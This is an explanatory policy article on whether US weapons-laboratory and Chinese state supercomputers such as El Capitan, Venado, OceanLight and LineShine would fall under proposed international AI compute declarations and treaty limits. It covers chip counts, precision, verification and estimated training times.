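# Government supercomputers at national laboratories in international AI compute declarations

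## What are national laboratory supercomputers, and what is an AI compute declaration?

National laboratory supercomputers are very large computers that governments own and run at their research sites. In the United States, most of these sites belong to the Department of Energy. Three of them, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, design or engineer nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the nuclear stockpile. China also has very large machines at state supercomputing centres. Governments bought this hardware mainly to simulate physical systems, including weapons, but much of it can also train AI models.

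An AI compute declaration would be a state's formal statement to other states of what AI computing hardware it holds, where that hardware is and, in some designs, what work it does. No agreement in force requires one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight detailed proposals for controlling AI hardware by treaty, and half of them don't specify how much computing would trigger the rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full treaty text but acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. The evidence on how government machines would be treated therefore comes from drafts and arms control. Scher and colleagues point out that an old treaty with a similar clause shows that states can agree to such a thing, not that it would work for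 AI.

### Why weapons laboratories own supercomputers

The United States stopped underground nuclear explosive testing in 1992. Three years later, it launched the Stockpile Stewardship Program to keep its nuclear weapons safe and working without nuclear tests (NNSA, 2024). The program combines computer modelling, non-nuclear experiments and advanced diagnostic tools, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Security* page.

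This takes some of the fastest computers in the world, even though the weapons already exist and the laboratories tested their designs, because nuclear explosions are hard to model accurately enough. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) describes a nuclear weapon as an energy amplifier. Ordinary high explosive squeezes a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts, and that reaction drives further stages. A kilogram of plutonium, fully fissioned, releases roughly 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, so a small disturbance early on can become a large change in the yield. Even the first stage is hard to model. The simplest theory of detonation often predicts the speed of the blast wave in a gas to within one or two per cent but misses other quantities, such as pressure, by 10 to 15 per cent, and the solid explosives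 inside weapons are harder to model than gases.

In the testing era, the laboratories could accept this. Their programs treated the weapon as a simplified, symmetrical object, and scientists tuned the results to data from real explosions. Programs tuned this way are reliable only for weapons close to a tested design, and the weapons keep changing. Plutonium ages, some original materials are no longer made, and replacement parts come from different manufacturing lines. Without new test data, the laboratories need three-dimensional simulations with much finer resolution that rely more on physics and less on tuning.

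The National Academies committee that considered how much computing is enough for this work concluded that the answer depends on the goal, and that a simulation resolving every relevant scale of length and time is out of reach. This matters for any treaty because the weapons laboratories therefore have no natural point at which they would be content to freeze the size of their machines.

The end of nuclear testing is a policy and could change. In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) noted that some people took this to mean explosive tests and others missile tests, and that later statements from the administration did not clarify which he meant. The underground experiment that NNSA (2026) announced on 30 September 2026 used only chemical explosives.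 In June, the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported on Lynx, a new Livermore machine for the same simulation programme, so the laboratories still need computing power.

### Open machines, classified machines and machines that move

Some government supercomputers, such as Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, are open-science machines, which researchers use for unclassified work and whose size is public. Classified machines are used for secret work, and sometimes their existence or size is secret too. Livermore's El Capitan is the best-known American example, though its existence and size are public. A laboratory may run both kinds. Tom's Hardware's *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance* described Livermore's plan for a companion machine for unclassified research, with 10 to 15 per cent of El Capitan's performance.

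A laboratory may start a supercomputer in open use and later move it to classified work. Livermore did this with Sequoia, which from then on worked only for the weapons simulation programme (Johnston, 2013, *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*). Livermore later accepted the finished El Capitan system in October 2024, ran unclassified programs on it over the winter, and moved it to the classified environment in March 2025 (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025, *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary*).

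El Capitan's first official speed measurement dates from November 2024, four months before the machine moved to secret work, so outsiders had a public figure for its hardware. Their knowledge of its work since the move depends largely on what the laboratory chooses to announce, such as the plan that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) published for AI assistants trained on classified data. The speed measurement will also become outdated if the laboratory adds or replaces chips.

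### How to count computing power

Proposals for AI agreements use two quantities with similar names, FLOP and FLOP/s. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run, the process that produces an AI model, is measured in total FLOP. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the training of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a machine's speed. El Capitan reached 1.742 × 10^18 FLOP/s in its first official measurement, in November 2024. That makes it an exascale machine, meaning it can perform at least 10^18 high-precision operations per second.

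Precision depends on how many bits a computer uses to store a number. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number about three. Weapons simulations rely on 64-bit arithmetic because small rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. Training an AI model tolerates much lower precision, which lets chips calculate far faster. AI accelerators are chips built for this low-precision work, and data-centre GPUs are the usual example. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

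To compare different chips, the drafts convert them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100, which Scher and colleagues set at 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or roughly 10^15. They also give the unit in a form that takes account of precision:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

TPP stands for total processing performance. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and the formula multiplies it by 2 because each step counts as two operations. For an H100 this gives 989 × 16, or 15,824. Their rule for counting FLOP has a similar safeguard. A developer must report either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher, so it cannot lower the reported size of a training run by choosing a convenient number format.

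Ignoring numerical precision causes especially bad errors with government machines. Dividing El Capitan's November 2024 result by the 16-bit speed of an H100 gives about 1,760 H100-equivalents. This is an undercount because the result comes from a 64-bit benchmark, and El Capitan's chips perform many more operations per second at 16 bits. Unless the agreement fixed the precision, a state could easily make its laboratory machines look small this way.

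The size of a training run is its computing speed multiplied by its duration. Ten thousand H100-equivalents running at half their rated speed perform about 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so they would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

### What a declaration would contain

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides declarations into two kinds. Declarations of ownership cover who holds large clusters of AI chips, and declarations of use cover what those clusters have been used for.

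The draft by Scher and colleagues shows what the hardware part might look like. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state would submit a register listing the location, type and quantity of its AI chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The register includes connections because a thousand chips would struggle to train one large model together without a fast network. The draft's examples of clusters include "every supercomputer", with no exception there for government ones.

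Baker and colleagues want a declaration of use to go much further and include the trained models, the training code, and the data used in training and operation. They want states to submit all this through confidentiality-preserving technology, meaning hardware that runs an agreed test on secret material and releases only a short answer, such as pass or fail. Under the treaty draft, operators would also declare the workloads on their chips, and inspectors could rerun some of them to see whether the results match.

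Baker and colleagues argue that ownership is the less sensitive of the two because a list of data centres gives a competitor little to copy. They consider the objection that an enemy could use the list for targeting, and reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The 1991 START I treaty on strategic weapons included a classified exchange of coordinates and site diagrams.

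That argument applies fairly well to American weapons laboratories, whose addresses and main machines are already public. The argument about use applies poorly, because Baker and colleagues have in mind mostly the trade secrets of AI companies. The programs and data on a weapons machine may be Restricted Data, the US legal category for secret information about the design and production of nuclear weapons and their materials. Their framework does cover non-AI work, since a verifier would need to confirm that a cluster said to be doing such work really was, but at a weapons laboratory that work is the most secret thing the laboratory does.

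### Is the declaration correct, and is it complete?

Inspectors check that a state's declaration is correct, meaning that everything it lists exists and does what the state described. They separately check that the declaration is complete, meaning that the state left nothing out.

Nuclear inspectors learned from experience that a declaration can be correct but incomplete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. In 1991, the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, according to a Department of Energy timeline of these safeguards. In 1995, its Board of Governors reaffirmed that safeguards should verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. According to the IAEA, this effort led in May 1997 to a model for the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens what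 a state declares and where inspectors may go.

Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways an AI compute declaration can be incomplete, which are undeclared clusters and undeclared use of known clusters. Public information is only partly sufficient for finding undeclared clusters. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of those 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but it had tied only 15 per cent of the total to particular facilities. It looked only at large sites, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

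The building at Livermore is easy to find, but verifying what its computers are used for is harder. A laboratory could accurately list every chip in a machine, describe the machine's work as weapons simulation, and still use it for two months of the year to train a large language model. A count of the chips would not reveal this. A secret machine at an unlisted site poses an older problem, seen in Iraq, of something missing from the register. The two problems require different methods, and success with one is little evidence of success with the other.

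### Declared, excluded or capped

An agreement could treat a classified government machine in three ways.

An international agreement could require a state to declare a national laboratory supercomputer. The register would then list the machine, its site and its chips, and other parties would have some right to check. The agreement could still restrict foreign inspectors' access to a weapons laboratory. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows lighter physical access and more automated monitoring at facilities sensitive for national security. Arms controllers have long used managed access, which is inspection under agreed restrictions such as covered equipment or limited routes.

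A treaty could let a state leave a national laboratory supercomputer out of its AI compute declaration under a national security exclusion, a clause that allows the state to withhold sites or information it judges sensitive. Other parties would then have no entry to check and, if the clause were broad, could not be sure how much hardware the state had left out.

Alternatively, the agreement could let a state keep some machines free of inspection, provided that their combined capacity stayed below an agreed number of H100-equivalents. The other parties would not know what these machines were used for, but they could calculate the maximum amount of computation the machines could perform. Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to small private clusters. They would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, because hardware of that size would need about two years to complete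 a training run large enough to fall under their proposed ban.

The same calculation is less reassuring for a national laboratory. If the allowance were 10,000 H100-equivalents (an illustrative figure), running them at half speed for a year would yield about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly fifteen times the largest training runs of 2024. A cap also removes only the inspection of the work, since someone still has to verify the hardware by counting the chips.

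## How are the US weapons laboratories using their machines for AI?

The scope of an exclusion or allowance would depend on which machines the laboratories own and how they already use them. Los Alamos runs a commercial AI model on a classified supercomputer, and the three weapons laboratories have used AI to design a vehicle for weapons flight tests. Los Alamos also wants to train its own large models on data from weapons tests. Almost everything outsiders know about this work comes from the laboratories, NNSA and their suppliers, which have good reasons to advertise it but little reason to publish how much computing time it takes.

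### The machines in late 2026

El Capitan is no longer the fastest computer on the public lists. TOP500 (2026) ranked a Chinese machine, LineShine, first in both its June and November editions. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that El Capitan came second in November, Frontier third and Aurora fourth. The top ten did not change between editions, so the detailed figures from June still hold. In June, TOP500 (2026) listed El Capitan at 1.809 × 10^18 FLOP/s and 29.7 megawatts, Frontier at 1.353 × 10^18 FLOP/s and 24.6 megawatts, and Aurora at 1.012 × 10^18 FLOP/s and 38.7 megawatts.

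Frontier, at Oak Ridge, uses AMD accelerators, and Aurora, at Argonne in Illinois, uses Intel ones. Both are open-science machines, so the United States could declare them without exposing weapons work. Oak Ridge has since opened Lux, which also uses AMD hardware. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) described Lux as the first supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to science.

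The chip counts for the weapons laboratories come from the laboratories' own documents, mainly Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* and an announcement about Venado by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

| Machine | Laboratory | Chips suited to AI | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | 44,544 AMD MI300A | Classified since March 2025 |
| Tuolumne | Livermore | About 4,600 AMD MI300A | Unclassified |
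| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 NVIDIA GH200 | Classified since 2025 |
| Mission | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Rubin, number not announced | Classified only, from 2027 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Rubin, number not announced | Unclassified, from 2027 |

Each of El Capitan's chips combines a conventional processor with a GPU, and the whole machine is equivalent to roughly 44,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Livermore prepared it for AI before moving it to secret work. LeGendre and Bertsch list a neural network among the programs the laboratory ran to decide whether to accept the machine. They also describe how engineers adapted the software that launches very large jobs so that it suited AI work. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) quoted Bradley Wallin, a deputy director, as saying that Livermore was "still exploring the full role AI will play".

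Livermore also has an unclassified AI cluster called Matrix, with 112 H100s. It is much smaller than El Capitan but seven times the size of the largest cluster that the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

Venado went from open to classified work much as Sequoia and El Capitan did. It opened in 2024, and in its first year researchers used it to study materials, disease treatment and the electricity grid. Los Alamos then moved it to a classified network, as it had always planned.

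Los Alamos's next supercomputers will be Mission and Vision, which HPE is building with NVIDIA chips. Mission will replace Crossroads and run only classified work, while Vision will have similar AI capabilities but be used for unclassified research, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). HPE promises that Mission will perform four times as well as its predecessor. The laboratory first expected both machines to be operational in 2027, subject to funding from Congress, but NNSA (2026) now expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

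Outsiders know Mission's design in some detail but not its size. NVIDIA has published the number of standalone conventional processors planned for it, 2,300, but not the number of GPUs, which is the figure that matters for AI. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) describes Starlight, a first instalment of Mission due in late 2026, as two racks with 72 Rubin GPUs each, and says each Rubin GPU should deliver over 12 times the AI performance of a GPU in Venado. By that ratio, the two racks would provide about two-thirds of Venado's total AI performance. The laboratory did not state the numerical precision behind the ratio, and the advantage may be smaller at the 16 bits that treaty drafts use. Even so, a limit on the number of chips that did not adjust for their speed would go out of date within one generation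 of hardware.

Mission and Vision will also let several groups of users run different work at the same time, so one part of a machine could train a model while the rest simulated a warhead. An inspector therefore could not assume that a machine does only simulation or only AI in a given month.

Sandia has no machine in the TOP500's top ten, and its researchers share the larger computers at the other two laboratories. Los Alamos describes Venado as a resource for all three NNSA laboratories, and Livermore planned access to El Capitan for the same three. The best public account of Sandia's AI work concerns software. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that Sandia researchers are developing AI tools for detecting threats and supporting decisions in nuclear command and control.

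### Commercial models on classified computers

In August 2025 Los Alamos announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason through problems in steps. Staff at all three weapons laboratories would be able to use it. Los Alamos said Venado would now be used to study subjects including plutonium ageing and protection against biological threats.

More recently, the head of NNSA, Williams (2026), wrote in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the government laboratories have a licence for a frontier commercial model, which he did not name, with safety restrictions adjusted for national security work. The laboratories load it onto air-gapped classified computers, which have no connection to outside networks, and only the US government sees the output.

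An AI company normally serves its models from data centres where it can see how customers use them. Its records could help an inspector check how a model had been used. When a model runs on a laboratory's air-gapped machine, only the laboratory has such records.

Los Alamos and Williams mostly describe inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues puts its size limits on training, and OpenAI trained o3 before Los Alamos installed it. A declaration about OpenAI's clusters would therefore cover the computation used to train the model, and one about Venado would cover only its later use. But the same chips can do both, and a laboratory can train an existing model further on secret data, which takes much less computation than training one from scratch. Livermore's 2024 plan for AI assistants trained on classified data suggests that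 the laboratories want more than unmodified commercial products.

Los Alamos has also begun to let AI direct some of its scientific work. It has developed a system called URSA, in which AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) propose a hypothesis, choose software to test it, launch a simulation, analyse the output and refine the next attempt. NVIDIA reports that URSA runs on Venado and will move to Mission and Vision. When URSA runs, the AI and the simulation are parts of one job. A log that recorded the job only as "simulation" would be accurate but would omit the AI model that selected the simulations.

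### The Genesis Mission and Aires Tide

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and intends to link the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI models into one platform. The department began to distribute money on a large scale in July 2026 (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Much of the programme is civilian. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of its projects, in fields that include fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*).

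Williams wrote that the programme will draw on the government's classified datasets, and that NNSA will use it to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production. He wants the laboratories to be able to quickly design new kinds of nuclear weapon beyond those the United States already plans to build. Because the programme funds both civilian and weapons work, a treaty could not classify its computers as civilian or military by their funding source.

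The first product NNSA has shown from Genesis is Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. Scientists designed it with AI and 3D-printed it. NNSA (2026) reported that the scientists used both Venado and El Capitan for the design. In May 2026 they dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet over an Army test range in Utah, and both tests succeeded.

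NNSA says the method was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. It did not publish the costs behind those ratios or identify the project it used for comparison. The ratios also combine the effects of AI and 3D printing, so they are weak evidence of how much the AI contributed. And a vehicle that carries instruments is much easier to design than a warhead, which Williams acknowledges takes years to develop.

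The United States could truthfully have described the computing behind Aires Tide as weapons engineering, but it was also frontier AI work on two of the largest machines the laboratories have. The category "weapons work" is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine is doing AI. If an agreement required countries to declare only the purpose of a job, the declaration would not show which method the laboratory had used.

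### Training on weapons data

Los Alamos National Laboratory wants to go further and build its own models. *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, a paper from the laboratory, proposes using its experimental data, including data from weapons tests, "to build frontier-class AI models for defense and research". The laboratory expects such models to speed up the design, testing and production of weapons.

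The Los Alamos document is a bid for funding. Its listed contact is an adviser in the laboratory's government affairs office, and the plan depends on what the laboratory calls sustained investment. The document does not define "frontier-class" or state how large the models would be. It is good evidence of what Los Alamos would like to do, but it provides no evidence that a large training run has taken place.

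If each of Venado's 2,560 GPUs matches an H100 and runs at half its rated speed, the machine would need about three months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the scale of the largest training runs of 2024. Companies have since moved well beyond that scale, so training what they would call a frontier-class model would require El Capitan or the machines that Los Alamos has on order. The laboratory may have a narrower model in mind, such as one that covers little beyond materials under extreme pressure, which could take far less computing.

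According to the CSIS analysis, the laboratories' data would be valuable because AI companies are running short of good text from the internet, and the laboratories hold decades of measurements that nobody else has. The laboratories can also produce new data. A model suggests an experiment, a supercomputer simulates it in detail, and the results are used to train the next version of the model. Congress has provided $150 million through 2026 for the laboratories to work with industry on what the law calls "transformational artificial intelligence models".

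This cycle would complicate any declaration of use. Suppose El Capitan spent a month simulating how a metal deforms, and Los Alamos then trained a model on the output. The simulation would be ordinary physics at 64-bit precision, and nothing about the job would look like AI training, even though it produced the training data, the model's scarcest input. Treaty drafts that count only the FLOP in a training run would leave out the simulation, and drafts that cover training data would require the laboratory to disclose where the data came from.

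### A classified cloud

In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud, set up with Amazon Web Services, for Secret/Restricted Data (Restricted Data classified at the Secret level). NNSA called it the first cloud environment authorised across its whole organisation to process such data. In a cloud, a customer uses a provider's computing capacity over a network and does not need a separate machine for each site. Classified computing for nuclear weapons can therefore no longer be thought of as only a set of machines in laboratory buildings.

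The cloud connects NNSA's laboratories, factories and other sites so that the people who design a component and those who make it can use the same tools. NNSA listed product development, engineering, simulation and data analysis among the cloud's uses. The cloud will also host NNSA's first Genesis Mission work, so some of the government's classified AI computing may run there rather than on El Capitan or Venado.

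NNSA did not announce where the hardware is, how many chips it contains or how many of them are AI accelerators. It may be small. Much of what NNSA describes is engineering software that does not need accelerators, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the hardware could be used to train a large model. The arrangement matters more as a precedent than for its current size, because NNSA could expand it without building another supercomputer.

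Classified computing in commercial data centres also makes an exclusion harder to write. If a treaty excluded listed laboratory sites, a classified cloud in a company's data centre could fall outside the exclusion, and the United States would have to declare it. If the treaty excluded any computer that processes Restricted Data, the exclusion could extend into commercial data centres. Other states would then have to trust that the excluded part of a building was no bigger than the United States claimed. A cap would create a similar problem, since the parties would need to agree whether rented chips count towards the government's allowance or the company's total.

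CSIS also warns that when AI companies work closely with weapons laboratories, an intruder trying only to steal a commercial model may end up in systems close to nuclear work. The United States could then mistake the theft for preparation for an attack on its nuclear deterrent. The government would also be wary of foreign monitoring equipment in a commercial data centre that served NNSA.

### What is already public

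A hardware declaration would reveal little new about the older machines. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory publishes a table of its computers for users. A version from about 2025 lists 29 machines, including 11 in the secure facility that houses El Capitan. For most of them, the table gives the number of nodes (the individual computers that make up the machine), the processor type, the supplier and the network that connects the nodes. Of the details that Scher and colleagues want in their register, only the serial numbers would be wholly new for El Capitan.

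However, public figures for the number of chips in El Capitan differ. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LC facilities resources* gives 43,808. *Reference Systems* gives 44,544, but also lists 11,520 nodes with four chips each, which would make 46,080. The June 2026 TOP500 list gives a peak speed about one per cent higher than Livermore's figure, which would imply about 45,000 chips at the same speed per chip. Some counts probably leave out nodes that users cannot reach, and the laboratory may have added hardware after it wrote the earlier documents. Even so, the gap between the lowest and highest figures is 2,272 chips, nearly as many as Venado's 2,560 GPUs. An inspector would need a physical count, or at least an agreed rule about which chips to include.

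Power figures are even less precise. *Reference Systems* gives none, and a technical page titled *El Capitan* lists the machine's power draw as 30 megawatts on the speed benchmark and 34.8 megawatts at its peak. Such figures are enough to confirm that a very large computer exists, but too imprecise to settle a dispute over two thousand chips.

A declaration would reveal more about newer systems, including how many GPUs Mission and Vision contain and what hardware serves the classified cloud. It may also reveal more about Lynx at Livermore. Exchange Monitor reported that Lynx is part of an NNSA effort to try out the next generation of supercomputers, so its successors could be considerably larger. The laboratories publish information about their machines by choice and could stop at any time, whereas a treaty would oblige them to keep other states informed.

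There is little public information about how El Capitan is used. LeGendre and Bertsch include a chart of its jobs, sorted by size, that covers 1 January to 16 March 2025, when the machine moved to classified work. Since then, Livermore and NNSA have announced individual achievements such as Aires Tide, but they have not published what share of the machine's time goes to AI, which models run on it, or whether anyone has trained a large model there.

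## Would these machines count as AI compute under the proposed limits?

Outsiders don't know how much of El Capitan's time goes to AI, but they know enough about its hardware to calculate what it could do. It would exceed most of the limits in the published proposals, and a training run on it could exceed the strictest limit on new runs in less than a day. China's best-documented state machines are slower at AI work, but could exceed the same limit in days or weeks. Some of them have no separate AI accelerators, so a treaty might not cover them.

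### The limits in the proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the numerical limits from the four proposals that include them. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, these are three proposals from 2025, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Speed banned above | Speed licensed or monitored above |
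|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for existing models) | 10^22 FLOP | No limit given | 16 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No limit given | No limit given | No limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

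The thresholds for the proposed training bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. They wanted a margin of safety because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computation. The bans at 10^27 FLOP would allow training runs more than 300 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

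The draft by Scher and colleagues applies its lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, to post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. The weapons laboratories would probably reach this limit first, since they already run commercial models and could train them further on secret data.

Limits on training would affect a weapons laboratory differently from limits on speed. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so El Capitan could simulate warheads all year without counting towards a training limit. But if a speed limit applied to hardware regardless of its use, a fast enough machine would exceed it even if it never trained a model. If the speed limit applied only to AI work, the laboratory could keep the machine, but someone would have to verify what it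 was being used for.

### El Capitan

Earlier counts of El Capitan's chips differ, but 44,544 is a reasonable starting point. AMD (2025) rates each MI300A at 980.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Together that makes:

44,544 × 980.6 × 10^12 ≈ 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Training never reaches the rated speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, El Capitan would perform about 1.75 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 16 hours, 10^25 in under seven days and 10^27 in about 660 days. In two days, it could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. It would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about an hour and a half.

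The machine is also more than four times as fast as the speed at which Miotti and colleagues would impose a ban. It is too slow to be banned under Aguirre's proposal but far faster than the speed at which he would require a licence.

The monitoring limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues may be the hardest for a weapons laboratory to accept. For any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report all the training code and data in advance. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. El Capitan, at Livermore, would perform 10^22 FLOP in under ten minutes, so almost any serious training job on it would need a Chinese inspector's approval unless the parties agreed on lighter access for sensitive sites. The draft anticipates that training data may be classified, and it would bar inspectors from removing data or storage devices.

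These results don't depend much on the exact number of chips. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also publishes a comparison of El Capitan with smaller related systems, which lists El Capitan as having 46,080 chips. Using this higher count shortens the 16 hours by about half an hour.

The same comparison puts El Capitan's 16-bit peak at 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, well under half of what AMD's rating implies, and doesn't explain the difference. AMD's rating is probably the better guide. El Capitan has reached 1.67 × 10^19 FLOP/s on a benchmark that mixes 16-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. That would be 38 per cent of the peak based on AMD's rating but 92 per cent of the laboratory's peak, which is suspiciously high for a machine that reaches 66 per cent of its peak on the ordinary 64-bit test. Even with the laboratory's figure, El Capitan would pass 10^24 FLOP in 38 hours and exceed the 10^19 speed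 limit.

Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is more sensitive to how speed is counted. AMD rates El Capitan's MI300A chip twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and twice as fast again when software can skip zeros in the data, a technique called sparsity. Counting at 8 bits with sparsity raises El Capitan's rated speed to 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is over the limit. The TPP formula that Scher and colleagues use avoids this problem because it excludes sparsity and gives an MI300A the same score at 8 bits as at 16.

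Smaller laboratory machines would count too. Tuolumne could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days, and Venado in about eleven. The Livermore comparison also lists El Dorado, a machine at Sandia with 1,536 of the same AMD chips. At 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, it would need a licence under Aguirre's proposal.

### OceanLight and LineShine

OceanLight is a Chinese exascale machine that is missing from the public rankings, and outsiders know its specifications mainly from research papers. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* reports that the largest tested configuration had 107,520 nodes. Each node has one SW26010-Pro processor, rated at 55.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic:

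107,520 × 55.3 × 10^12 ≈ 5.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s

OceanLight's speed is equivalent to about 6,000 H100s, or roughly a seventh of El Capitan's. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would need just under five days to reach 10^24 FLOP, seven weeks to reach 10^25 and 13 years to reach 10^27. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives a slightly smaller machine of 102,400 nodes, which barely changes these estimates. The Next Platform guessed that the full system might have 163,840 nodes. Even at that size, OceanLight would fall just short of the 10^19 FLOP/s threshold in Miotti and colleagues' ban, which would cover El Capitan.

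Forty per cent of rated speed is probably too generous an assumption for OceanLight. *BAGUALU* (Ma, He and Qiu, 2022) reported training a very large model on about 96,000 of its nodes at a little over 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly a fifth of their rated speed. At that pace OceanLight would take nearly 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and almost four months to reach 10^25. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* noted that the machine's publicised AI speed had changed from 4.4 to 5.3 exaflops, and took this as a sign that the published numbers were unreliable. The higher number may be the rated speed of 96,000 processors, which works out to exactly 5.3 exaflops. The measured training speed is more useful to a treaty negotiator than either number.

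LineShine, the machine in Shenzhen that leads the TOP500, is more capable. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) puts its peak at about 11 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, equivalent to about 11,000 H100s. The table assumes 40 per cent utilisation for every machine.

| Machine | Rated 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
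|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 4.4 × 10^19 | 44,000 | 16 hours | 6.6 days | 660 days |
| LineShine | 1.1 × 10^19 | 11,000 | 2.6 days | 26 days | 7 years |
| OceanLight | 5.9 × 10^18 | 6,000 | 4.9 days | 49 days | 13 years |
| Tuolumne | 4.5 × 10^18 | 4,600 | 6.4 days | 64 days | 18 years |
| Venado | 2.5 × 10^18 | 2,600 | 11 days | 114 days | 31 years |

LineShine is so close to the 10^19 FLOP/s limit proposed by Miotti and colleagues that whether it exceeds the limit depends on how many nodes it has. Dongarra lists 22,680, which would put it about 9 per cent over. Some research papers describe the full machine as having 20,480, which would put it about 1 per cent under. Lockwood, who collects supercomputer specifications on a personal website, inferred 23,552 from a diagram of the machine's network but said its full size was somewhat unclear.

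Like OceanLight, LineShine has trained models well below its rated speed. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* reports that LineShine sustained 1.54 × 10^18 FLOP/s while training a model to compress satellite images, about 16 per cent of the rated speed of 20,480 nodes. If LineShine did no better on other models, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in seven and a half days. Better software could narrow the gap, so a cautious rival would plan for the rated speed.

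### Is a many-core CPU an AI chip?

OceanLight and LineShine both run on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in most computers, though theirs are unusual in having hundreds of small cores that work in parallel. Many verification proposals, however, focus on accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to AI accelerators. They exclude CPUs and consumer GPUs, and leave open whether those chips could be used to break an agreement.

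Government supercomputers could count as AI compute, judging by the two Chinese machines, OceanLight and LineShine. According to The Next Platform, each small core in OceanLight's processor has separate circuits for 16-bit arithmetic. LineShine's LX2 processor goes further, with units in every core for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI training. Dongarra describes this as an alternative to attaching GPUs and reports that the machine supports both training and inference.

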